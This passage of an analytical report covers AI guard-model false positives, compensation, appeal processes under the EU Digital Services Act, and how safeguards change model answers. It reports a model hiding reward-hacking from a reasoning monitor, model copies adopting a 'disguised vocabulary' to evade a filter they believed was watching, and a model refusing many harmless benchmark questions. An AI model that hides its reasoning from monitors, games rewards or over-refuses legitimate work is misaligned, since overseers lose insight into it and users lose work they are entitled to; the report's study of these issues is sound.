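| User pays | They lose money as well as time | Probing costs something | It has less reason to fix errors |
| Company refunds | They lose only time | Probing is free if the refund is automatic | It loses revenue with each block |
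| Company pays per error | They recover some of the value of their time | They may try to collect payments | It has a strong reason to fix errors |

Refunds have to be automatic to do much good. Almost nobody will file a claim for 6.5 cents, so a company that refunds only on request will keep nearly all the money. A monthly free allowance is an automatic refund with a limit, and the limit makes it work better than a full refund against bulk attacks.

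Compensation would cost little per conversation. In the example of 10 million conversations with a false positive rate of 0.05%, a guard model makes about 5,000 mistakes. At $5 each, the company would pay $25,000, or a quarter of a cent per conversation. If it raised prices slightly to cover this, the people who benefit from a safer service would share a cost that now falls mostly on a few specialists.

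It is hard to decide what counts as an error. If the company decides, it can avoid paying by widening its rules until they cover harmless questions, as Fable 5's original biology rules did. Cash payments would also attract fraud, because someone could write harmless requests that look dangerous, spend 1.6 cents on each and collect $5. Account credit with a monthly cap would make this much less profitable.

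Compensation also changes where a company wants to set its threshold. The best threshold depends on how the cost of a false trigger compares with the cost of a miss, but a company responds to the share of each that it pays itself. Suppose it pays a share *s* of the cost of false triggers and a share *m* of the cost of misses. The threshold that minimizes its own costs is

*sC*_false / (*sC*_false + *mC*_miss).

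If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false trigger and the company pays the same share of both, its threshold matches the right one for society, about 0.1%. If it pays the full cost of misses but only a tenth of the cost of false triggers, its threshold falls to about 0.01%, and it blocks far too many people. If it pays the full cost of false triggers but only a tenth of the cost of misses, its threshold rises to about 1%, and the public faces too much danger.

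A catastrophe caused by biological weapons could cost far more than any company is able to pay. If a company then had to fully compensate the people it wrongly blocks, it could end up taking too many risks with other people's lives. For lesser harms, such as abusive messages or simple malware, the company can pay for more of the damage it fails to prevent, so the case for compensating the people it wrongly blocks is much stronger.

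## Giving people notice and a way to appeal

A company can compensate people only for mistakes it knows about, and the person affected is often the first to notice one. To report it, that person has to know what happened and have someone to complain to. Social media companies have handled such complaints for much longer than AI companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes them publish the results, so their record shows what an appeal process can fix and how it fails.

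### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Act covers decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union (2022), gives users three rights:

- A statement of reasons. The company has to tell the user what it restricted, which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision.
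- An internal complaint. The user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise the answer, so a platform can't leave it entirely to software.
- Outside dispute settlement. The user can take the case to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which normally has 90 days to decide.

The outside body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must cooperate in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins. The user pays little or nothing. A platform therefore saves money by correcting an obvious mistake before the body rules on it.

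Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process*, a legal commentary on the Act, that any hosting service (one that stores what users provide) must give users a statement of reasons. Only online platforms, which also spread that material to the public, must offer the complaint route and outside settlement. Husovec agrees to a limited extent with critics who want the strength of these rights to depend on how severe the decision is, with a full process for closing an account and a lighter one for labeling a post.

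### How often platforms reverse themselves

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies also reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

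Reversal rates vary widely between platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, but the rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Differences in accuracy alone can't explain this range. For example, a marketplace may restore a listing as soon as the seller sends a missing document. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers rarely admit a mistake.

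Few users take their complaint to an outside body. In that half-year, these bodies received 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. According to Maynard, 85.5% of the disputes they decided went against the platform. That is far above the Commission's 52%, and many of the extra losses may have been cases where the platform sent no evidence.

### When platforms withhold the evidence

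Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, publishes enough detail to show the problem. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default ruling in the user's favor. Its *Transparency Report* of May 2026 covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform overturned after a review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
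| Platform upheld after a review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default ruling for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. Counting default rulings as reversals would raise that to 88%, but a default ruling means only that the platform didn't send the content. The center's first *Transparency Report* (2025) led with a single overturn rate of more than three-quarters, which is much harder to interpret.

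Even the 59% is a poor guide to how often platforms wrongly cut people off, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful content up. The center overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove a post and 35% of account suspensions. Suspensions most resemble a ban from an AI service, and review has failed most badly for them. More than 5,000 suspension disputes were eligible, but the center received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent the short biography from the user's profile, which was little use.

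So few cases were reviewed that we can infer almost nothing about the rest from the 35%. The share of mistakes among all 5,000 suspensions could be anywhere from about 1%, if every unreviewed suspension was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Platforms also influence which cases are reviewed, since they decide what to send, and they may find it easier to send evidence when their case is strong.

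A default ruling may not help the user much either. The center still doesn't get consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions, and it hears from frustrated users every week. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report similar problems at User Rights, a Berlin body where two of them work. In cases where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, 66% of decisions were based on missing information. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms.

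User Rights had more success with a simpler step. At the start of a case, it forwards the user's explanation to the platform and invites the platform to reconsider. 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform reversing its decision at this stage. Some platforms apparently correct many mistakes once someone looks at them again, though at one platform the rate was only about 2%.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

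Anthropic publishes similar totals for the accounts it bans. The 2026 figures come from the July update of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page, and the late 2025 figures come from the January edition. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
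| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, so banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, but reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the previous half-year. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

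#### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The table doesn't include the number of acceptable accounts, which is needed to calculate Anthropic's false positive rate. The overturn rate covers only people who appealed, and they are not a random sample. Someone who lost years of work has more reason to appeal than someone who had tried Claude once, and a spammer with a thousand accounts may not appeal at all.

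The totals don't even show what share of the bans were wrong. Let *w* be that share, *a* the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, and *r* the chance that a reviewer then reverses the ban. Reversals make up *war* of all bans, so for the first half of 2026

*w* = 0.37% / (*ar*).

The published totals are consistent with very different rates of wrongful bans. If half the wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers corrected 90% of those mistakes, about 0.8% of bans were wrong, or 93,000 accounts. If only 5% appealed and reviewers corrected half of those mistakes, nearly 15% of bans were wrong, or 1.7 million accounts.

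Many of the bans also have nothing to do with what people typed. Anthropic's help page on appeals lists opening an account from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban. A campaign against such accounts could change all the totals even if Anthropic judged conversations just as well as before. For the same reason, Anthropic's 10.6% can't be compared with the 30% for social media, where many complaints are about individual posts.

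### Ended chats and blocked messages

These totals cover only the most severe response. Anthropic's page gives no count of chats that Claude ended, messages that a guard model blocked, or complaints about either. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or blocked messages.

Both companies file more data under the Act, using templates designed for services that host content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the format doesn't always suit such a service. OpenAI's filing includes ChatGPT, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a reader could mistake a user who was only warned for one who lost access.

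#### How far the Act covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing the risks its service creates for users' well-being and fundamental rights (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

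ChatGPT's DSA designation doesn't settle what happens when a chat closes. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many conversations never involve a web search, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function itself. The right to an internal complaint and outside dispute settlement applies to online platforms, not to search engines. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two and that both are hosting services. If regulators agreed, the platform duties would presumably cover at least part of ChatGPT.

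The statement of reasons is the right most likely to cover a private chat, because the chat isn't spread to the public. Hosting services must give one when they suspend or terminate a service "in whole or in part" because a user's material breaks the law or their terms. Closing a chat over abuse could qualify, especially now that Anthropic's terms forbid cruelty toward its models. Fallback, which switches the user to a weaker model, is a less clear case, but it is at least similar to slowing down a service, which Husovec's table of restrictions lists as requiring reasons. A warning alone probably wouldn't count, since the same table puts warnings attached to content outside the duty.

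Until a court or regulator decides whether the Act requires an appeal for every closed chat, neither AI companies nor users can assume that it does.

### How the two companies handle appeals

Bai (2023) reports in *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* that OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms in November 2023. Anyone who faces enforcement action can currently appeal, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify" users with its reasons and "may reassess" the decision if they appeal. The company does commit to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds.

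| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against a ban | Form, after logging in to the banned account | Form, email or support |
| Appeal against a warning | Email | Link in the warning email, or a form |
| Published deadline for an answer | None | None |
| Who reviews | The Safeguards team | A human agent, for terminated accounts |
| Specific appeal for a closed chat or blocked message | None on its appeals page | None on its appeals page |

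Anthropic warns on its page that answers to appeals are taking longer than normal after a recent launch. Fast appeals matter most after a launch, because new guard models are likely to make new mistakes. Banned users can still log in to export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

OpenAI involves people more before a ban. Its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that software tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically, but that people have typically reviewed the individual violations that lead to a termination. Appealing can still be a considerable burden for the user. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* asks people who appeal for their user and organization IDs and any relevant context, but a user who doesn't know which message caused the warning can't supply useful context.

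Neither page shows how well the process works. The closest outside test covered reports of harmful content, not appeals. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU reporting form in 2025. A similar test of appeals would be easy to run with harmless messages known to trigger a guard model.

### Whether explanations and appeals help

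The best evidence on explanations comes from Reddit. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues analyzed 32 million posts and found that explaining a removal reduced the odds that the same user would have another post removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, so an automated notice could be useful too. They also surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

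Neither study assigned explanations at random, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways. The benefit also depends on having a rule to learn. A user whose post broke a community's format rule can fix the next one, but the scientist whose "Hello" triggered a fallback could have learned from an explanation only that he wasn't at fault, though knowing that would have saved him some time.

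Appeals seem to do less to improve how people feel. In a 2020 experiment, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways to appeal an automated moderation decision, and none made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal did. A company should therefore judge its appeal process by how many mistakes it corrects, not by whether users say they like it.

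Outside review may also lead to more careful first decisions. In a laboratory experiment published by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in 2022, platforms made fewer wrongful removals when they had to pay for the outside appeals they lost. Real platforms still lose many of their outside cases, so the fees may be too small, or the appeals too rare, to have the same effect.

### A process for AI services

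Unlike the outside bodies, an AI company already holds the evidence for an appeal, but it can lose that evidence by deleting the conversation. Fable's default retention period of 30 days is shorter than the six months that the Act gives platform users to complain. A company that offers a six-month window should keep the flagged passage, the rule, the guard model's version and its score for that long. It can store these separately from the chat and let users delete them if they give up the right to appeal.

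#### What the notice should say

The Act's list of reasons adapts well to a chat. The notice should tell the user:

- what the company restricted and when the restriction ends;
- whether the chat model or a guard model made the decision;
- which rule it applied;
- which message, file or search result caused it;
- what still works, and how to ask for a review.

A notice could read, "An automated check stopped this answer under our rule on malware. The cause was the file setup.txt, not your message. Your chat is saved and you can continue it. If this looks wrong, you can ask for a review by 5 June."

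Naming the file that triggered the ending can save an innocent user hours of rewording messages that didn't cause it. When the trigger was a weapons rule, the company can name the file without revealing the exact words or the score. If the company's standing instructions were the cause, it should tell the user, who can't fix them.

#### Who reviews, and how fast

The review should match the severity of the response, as Husovec suggests for social media. The deadlines in the table are judgment calls.

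| Response | Reviewer | Deadline | What a successful appeal restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or fallback | A slower automated check, with people reading a sample | One minute | An answer from the original model |
| Closed chat | A person | One day | The full chat, open to new messages |
| Timed block | A person | Four hours, or half the block if that is shorter | Access |
| Ban | A person who had no part in the ban | Three days | The account, its data and any paid time lost |

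When the user can continue the chat in a new branch, a feedback button is probably enough, as long as someone reads a sample of the reports.

When the company misses a deadline or can't find the evidence, it should restore access, unless a reviewer has specific reason to fear serious harm. This is the Appeals Centre's default rule, but it would work better inside the company, which can carry it out immediately. The rule also gives the company a reason to keep its records in order.

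A large company could afford enough people to review appeals. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 370 hours a day, which is enough work for about 46 people on eight-hour shifts. Many appeals from mass-produced accounts should take much less time.

Some people will submit many unfounded appeals. Maynard reports that YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in six months for manifestly unfounded complaints. The Act allows such suspensions only after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. An AI company should be at least as cautious, because a chemist whose conversations are often ended by mistake has good reason to appeal often. Losing an appeal should not count against a user unless the appeal was clearly dishonest.

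#### What to restore

Besides reopening the account or chat, the company should remove the mistaken violation from the user's record, which could otherwise contribute to a later ban. It should also refund any charge for the blocked request and tell the guard model's developers what went wrong.

If a successful appeal reveals a fault that affected other people, the company should correct their cases too, without waiting for them to appeal. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags a sentence in a popular programming tool's instructions. After one successful appeal, the company should find and reverse every block caused by that sentence.

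During an appeal, a banned user could keep read-only access to old conversations, except for material that is dangerous in itself. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* describes a similar arrangement for custom versions of ChatGPT, whose owners may still be able to use them privately while an appeal is pending but can't edit or share them.

### Auditing decisions nobody appeals

Appeals miss people who don't know they can appeal, don't have time, or are afraid of drawing more attention to themselves. The company can find their cases only by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

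Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts in six months, and its appeal and overturn rates are close to Anthropic's. It receives 3,500 appeals and reverses 370 bans. Reviewers then check 1,000 randomly chosen bans from the 96,500 that weren't appealed and conclude that 60 were mistakes.

| Bans | Number | Mistakes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 3,500 | 370 | Review of every appeal |
| Not appealed | 96,500 | about 5,790 | Estimate from the sample |
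| Total | 100,000 | about 6,160 | |

The margin of error on the sample is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points,

so between about 4,400 and 7,200 of the unappealed bans were mistakes. About 6.2% of all bans were wrong, well below the 10.6% overturn rate but far above the 0.37% of bans that the company reversed. Appeals had corrected only about one mistake in 17. If the service had 5 million acceptable accounts, the false positive rate over the six months was about 0.12%.

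At ten minutes a case, the audit would take about 167 hours. Reducing the margin to one point would require about 2,170 cases.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter more when true errors are rare. Suppose they recognize 90% of wrongful bans but also label 2% of correct bans as mistakes. The corrected estimate is then

(6% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) ≈ 4.5%.

The company can measure the reviewers' error rates by mixing in cases where it already knows the right answer. It should also include some accounts it never banned, and hide the original decisions so that reviewers can't simply agree with them.

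A simple random sample may include too few cases from small groups to estimate their error rates well. If 2% of the unappealed bans involved biology, the sample would contain only about 20 of them. The company should draw perhaps 300 from that group and weight them down to 2% when calculating the overall rate. It should do the same for languages in which it suspects the guard model performs badly. The same method works for blocked messages and closed chats, though each needs its own sample because their error rates may be very different.

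The audit intrudes on users' privacy because the people in the sample, unlike those who appeal, haven't asked anyone to read their conversations. Reviewers should see the flagged passage without the user's name and read more only when they can't judge it otherwise. When they find a mistake, the company should reverse the decision and tell the user.

The company should publish the audit's result beside its appeal totals. The Act already requires companies in its scope to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but they can comply without revealing much. OpenAI wrote under that heading in its 2024 report that a new moderation model had scored 42% better on an internal test. A user can't tell from that how many people the model wrongly flagged, but an audit would estimate that number.

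## Checking whether guard models change the model's behaviour

An audit can count the people a guard model wrongly stopped, but a guard model also affects people who still get an answer. Their answer may come from a different model, or from a weaker or more cautious form of the same model. If someone finds that Claude has become worse at their work, the cause may be a change in the model or in the systems around it.

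These layers can change what a user gets in four ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Change | What the user gets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An answer from another model | Documented by Anthropic and independent testers |
| Silent weakening | A worse answer from the same model, with no notice | Disclosed by Anthropic, but outsiders have not measured its size |
| Inserted warnings | A change of tone partway through a conversation | The warnings are documented, but their effect rests mostly on users' accounts |
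| Training effects | A model that behaves differently even with the guard model off | Conjecture, with some related experiments |

### When another model answers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% by one count and 55.56% by the other, which moved it from second place to 94th.

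Both scores are for the same model on the same questions. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the higher score includes Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused. The lower score counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The gap of 37.6 percentage points is therefore the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, not a measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

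The two scores also imply that Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 got that many right, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself correctly answered the other 55.6%. Fable 5 therefore got at least 89% of the questions it answered right. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but not the same safeguards. With fallback on, the safeguards lowered the score by about one percentage point at most. Without fallback, a developer would have got no answer to about four questions in ten.

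#### Two pass rates on different tasks

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. On tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing models, because the tasks also differed. Fable 5 also did some of the work on the diverted tasks, since the switch came partway through.

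The guard model selects the diverted tasks by subject, so they are not a random sample, which matters because the test's tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that, on one set of 105 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the easiest tier, 19.0% of the middle tier and none of the hardest. GPT-5.5 would pass 28% of a sample split evenly between the two easier tiers, but under 24% if only a quarter of the sample came from the easiest tier and the rest from the middle. A different mix of tasks could therefore produce almost the whole gap between 22.8% and 17.6%, even if the model stayed the same.

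GPT-5.5's results suggest otherwise. It scored 23.8% in the comparison that left out diverted tasks and 24.0% in the one that included them, so the diverted tasks were apparently no harder for it than the rest. Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% in the first comparison, which suggests that the weaker model accounts for much of Fable 5's lower rate. Fable 5's own pass rate on the diverted tasks with its safeguards off would settle the question, but outsiders can't measure it.

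The published figures are also inconsistent. If the safeguards diverted 35% of tasks, as the evaluators reported, the weighted average of the two pass rates should be 21.0%. The reported average is 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15%. The 35% may measure something else, such as the share of tasks with at least one flag.

#### Refused questions can be the easy ones

Some testers score only the questions the model answers, but this can also mislead. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran Fable 5 without fallback on eight biomedical tests. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 79.7% overall and 96.6% on the questions it answered.

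Fable 5 missed 258 questions, refusing 222 and getting 36 wrong. All three other models in the study answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly, so at least 179 of the refused questions were easy for all of them. Leaving out the refused questions gives Fable 5 a harder test than the full one, on which the other models scored 94.3% to 96.0%.

On a harder exam for medical specialists, only 13.0% of the questions Fable 5 missed were ones that all the other models got right. Refusals can therefore remove easy questions from one test and hard ones from another. A fair comparison would score every model only on the questions that all of them answered.

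### What substitution does to long tasks

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a direct test of substitution. It ran 445 trials of each model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, with the same software and effort setting.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the added safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with safeguards and fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% |

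Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials. If the other trials were unaffected, the score in those trials must have dropped by about 18 points to produce the overall loss of 3.7 points. But if all the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, so chance could explain the whole loss. Anthropic could narrow the margin by publishing results for each task, since both models attempted the same 89 tasks.

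Substitution matters much more on work that resembles hacking. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports tests of the September model with two Opus models as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, which tests the work of keeping online services running, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 passes), or 10.69% (28 passes) if those 195 tasks count as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), compared with 32 of the 195 that involved a fallback (16%). As with Agents' Last Exam, some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks.

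A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June version of Fable 5 with the July version, to which Anthropic had added a guard model for cybersecurity. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on diagnosing faults from a running system's records, but only by two points on connecting software systems, and it hardly changed on office work. Mercor attributes the drop to the new guard model. This is plausible because Anthropic had warned of more false triggers in debugging, but Mercor would need to show that the failed runs were the ones that fell back.

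A late block can be worse than an early one, because it leaves another model with half-finished work. The bioinformatics company LatchBio found that on most of its tests, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. Turning on fallback saves some of that progress, but the second model has to continue reasoning it did not begin.

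When blocks are rare, a blended score is a fair description of the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test on which Fable 5 scored about seven points higher. If the same lead held on the blocked questions, fallback lowered Fable 5's score by only about 0.6 points.

### The hidden limits of June 2026

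Users can see that a substitution has happened if the company shows a notice. But when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that Fable 5 itself would give deliberately weaker answers, without notice, to requests for help building frontier language models. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It covered systems for training very large models and the design of AI chips.

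Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original, which named three possible methods:

- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning a small part of the model to respond differently.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, said he could no longer trust the best available model for his work, and asked why Anthropic had not just used a classifier, as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about the effect on scientists who build AI models to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy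 Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's.

Anthropic told Goldman the next day that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces in full the statement in which Anthropic's developer account explained the original choice. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time, and that a hidden one can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that visible limits would mean more false triggers while it improved the classifiers.

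The change answered Lambert's objection but not Howard's, because Anthropic still restricted what other developers could do with the model.

#### Whether secrecy was worth it

Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive, because an attacker who gets a weakened answer has to test it to find out whether it is any good.

But secrecy works least well against the developers Anthropic most wanted this safeguard to stop. Companies that train frontier models are unusually well placed to run such tests, whether by running the code or by comparing Fable 5's answer with another model's. A student or a small laboratory is less likely to notice a change in the model's behaviour.

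A hidden false trigger can also do far more damage than a visible one. Someone who sees a fallback notice might lose five minutes, while someone who unknowingly builds on a weakened answer might lose a week or publish a wrong result. If the hidden error wastes 40 hours, that is 480 times the loss from a visible one, so a visible safeguard would be better for innocent users even if it made a few hundred times as many mistakes.

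The harm also extended beyond the 0.03% of traffic, because anyone doing AI research with Fable 5 had to wonder whether a poor answer was a mistake or deliberate. They could not appeal against a limit they could not see, and no outsider could check Anthropic's claim that false positives were rare.

Anthropic disclosed the policy, which is much better than hiding it. A company can reasonably keep a guard model's threshold and exact triggers secret, but it should disclose when a safeguard has changed an answer. Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, even with more false triggers as a result.

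Weakening a model while it runs can also have unintended effects. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5, but that the launched version did not increase those signs. Anthropic had tracked them as a possible welfare problem, but they also matter to users, since a model that keeps failing to finish its reasoning may give unpredictably bad answers.

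### Warnings inserted into the conversation

A company can also change the model's answers by adding text that the user doesn't see. In August 2025, people using Claude noticed that its tone changed in long conversations, and some got the model to reveal the cause. Once a chat reached a certain length, Anthropic's app added a long-conversation reminder to the user's messages, with instructions to avoid flattery and emojis, examine claims critically, and watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality.

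Anthropic had a good reason to add reminders to long conversations, because safety training can weaken as a conversation grows. But length is a crude trigger, since a novelist working on a manuscript got the same reminder as someone developing a delusion. Users complained that Claude turned cold in the middle of their work or hinted that they might be unwell.

The reminder certainly existed, since Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 refer to it by name. It is less certain how much it changed Claude's tone, because Anthropic had added similar wording to Claude's standing instructions that same month, and some of the coldness may have come from there. People who noticed no change also had no reason to post about it.

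Anthropic kept the reminder but became more open about it. In its September 2025 instructions for Sonnet 4.5, it tells Claude to carry on normally if the reminder isn't relevant. In later instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, it lists six kinds of reminder and explains that a classifier can trigger some of them.

OpenAI's routing of sensitive chats that autumn produced similar complaints, although the cause was a change of model. Users who had chosen GPT-4o, which many of them liked for its warmth, found that another model answered their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak notice, because users won't think to ask unless they already suspect a switch. In early October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress better and began routing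 sensitive messages to it.

An inserted warning and a switch of model can look the same to a user, because in both cases a friendly chatbot suddenly turns formal. Finding out which one happened requires the company's logs.

A company can measure the effect of a reminder by replaying the same conversations with the reminder, without it, and with neutral text of the same length. The neutral version matters because any interruption might change the tone. Raters who don't know which version they are reading can score the replies for warmth, accuracy and unfounded suggestions of illness. Some of the simulated users should show real signs of delusion, so that the company can learn whether the reminder helps them. Mehta's test of an exit tool suggested that even standing instructions can affect tone.

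### Whether training with a guard model changes the model

The last possibility is that a guard model affects the chat model's training, so that the chat model behaves differently even when the guard model is off. A company that trusts its guard model might do less to teach the chat model to refuse, which would make the chat model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Or the company might train on conversations that the guard model had cut short, which could instead teach the chat model to avoid whole subjects.

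Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 can't test either idea, because the two have the same weights and any effect of training would appear in both. Comparing Mythos 5 with its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, doesn't work either, because those models differ in many ways. Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly more willing to cooperate with misuse and less prone to refusing harmless requests, which is consistent with the company relying more on its guard models but could have other causes.

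Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on. In about 440 simulated misuse attempts per model, Fable 5 complied less than Opus 4.8. But requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the Fable 5 transcripts, so the result describes the whole product rather than Fable 5 alone. Anthropic's larger test of Mythos 5 alone used more scenarios and a second model as investigator, so the two results are not directly comparable.

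Related research shows that safety measures can change a model through training. Okonkwo and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4 in which ordinary safety training, without a guard model, lowered its scores on medical exams by three to five points.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and lowered its reward for signs of cheating. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. A guard model that only blocks users' requests after release doesn't affect the chat model's training, so it can't have this effect by itself. The same problem could happen if the company used the guard model's decisions to train the chat model.

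A model may also react to a guard that it wrongly believes is there. In its pre-release review of Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic found a faulty set-up in which several copies of the model were working in the same space and shutting down each other's programs. Some of them wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was reading their reasoning, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic saw only one such case, and it involved no real filter, but it suggests that a guard model could make a chat model's reasoning harder to monitor even without retraining.

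To test for a training effect directly, a company could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, using the guard model's decisions for only one of them. It would then test both with the guard model off. This would be expensive for a frontier model, but the company could try it on a small model first.

### How to test with the layers on and off

To find out what each layer does, a company can run the same tasks through five versions of its system.

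| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Main model, with the guard model recording but not acting | What the model can do, and which tasks would trigger a block |
| Main model and guard model, without fallback | How much a developer loses by default |
| Full product | What an ordinary user gets |
| Fallback model alone | What a user would get from the weaker model throughout |
| Main model with inserted warnings, and no other layer acting | What the warnings do by themselves |

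The first version matters most, because it shows how the main model performs on the tasks that the guard model would divert. Let *d* be the share of tasks that the full product diverts, *m* the main model's pass rate on those tasks when nothing stops it, and *v* the pass rate after diversion. The loss from substitution is then

*d*(*m* − *v*).

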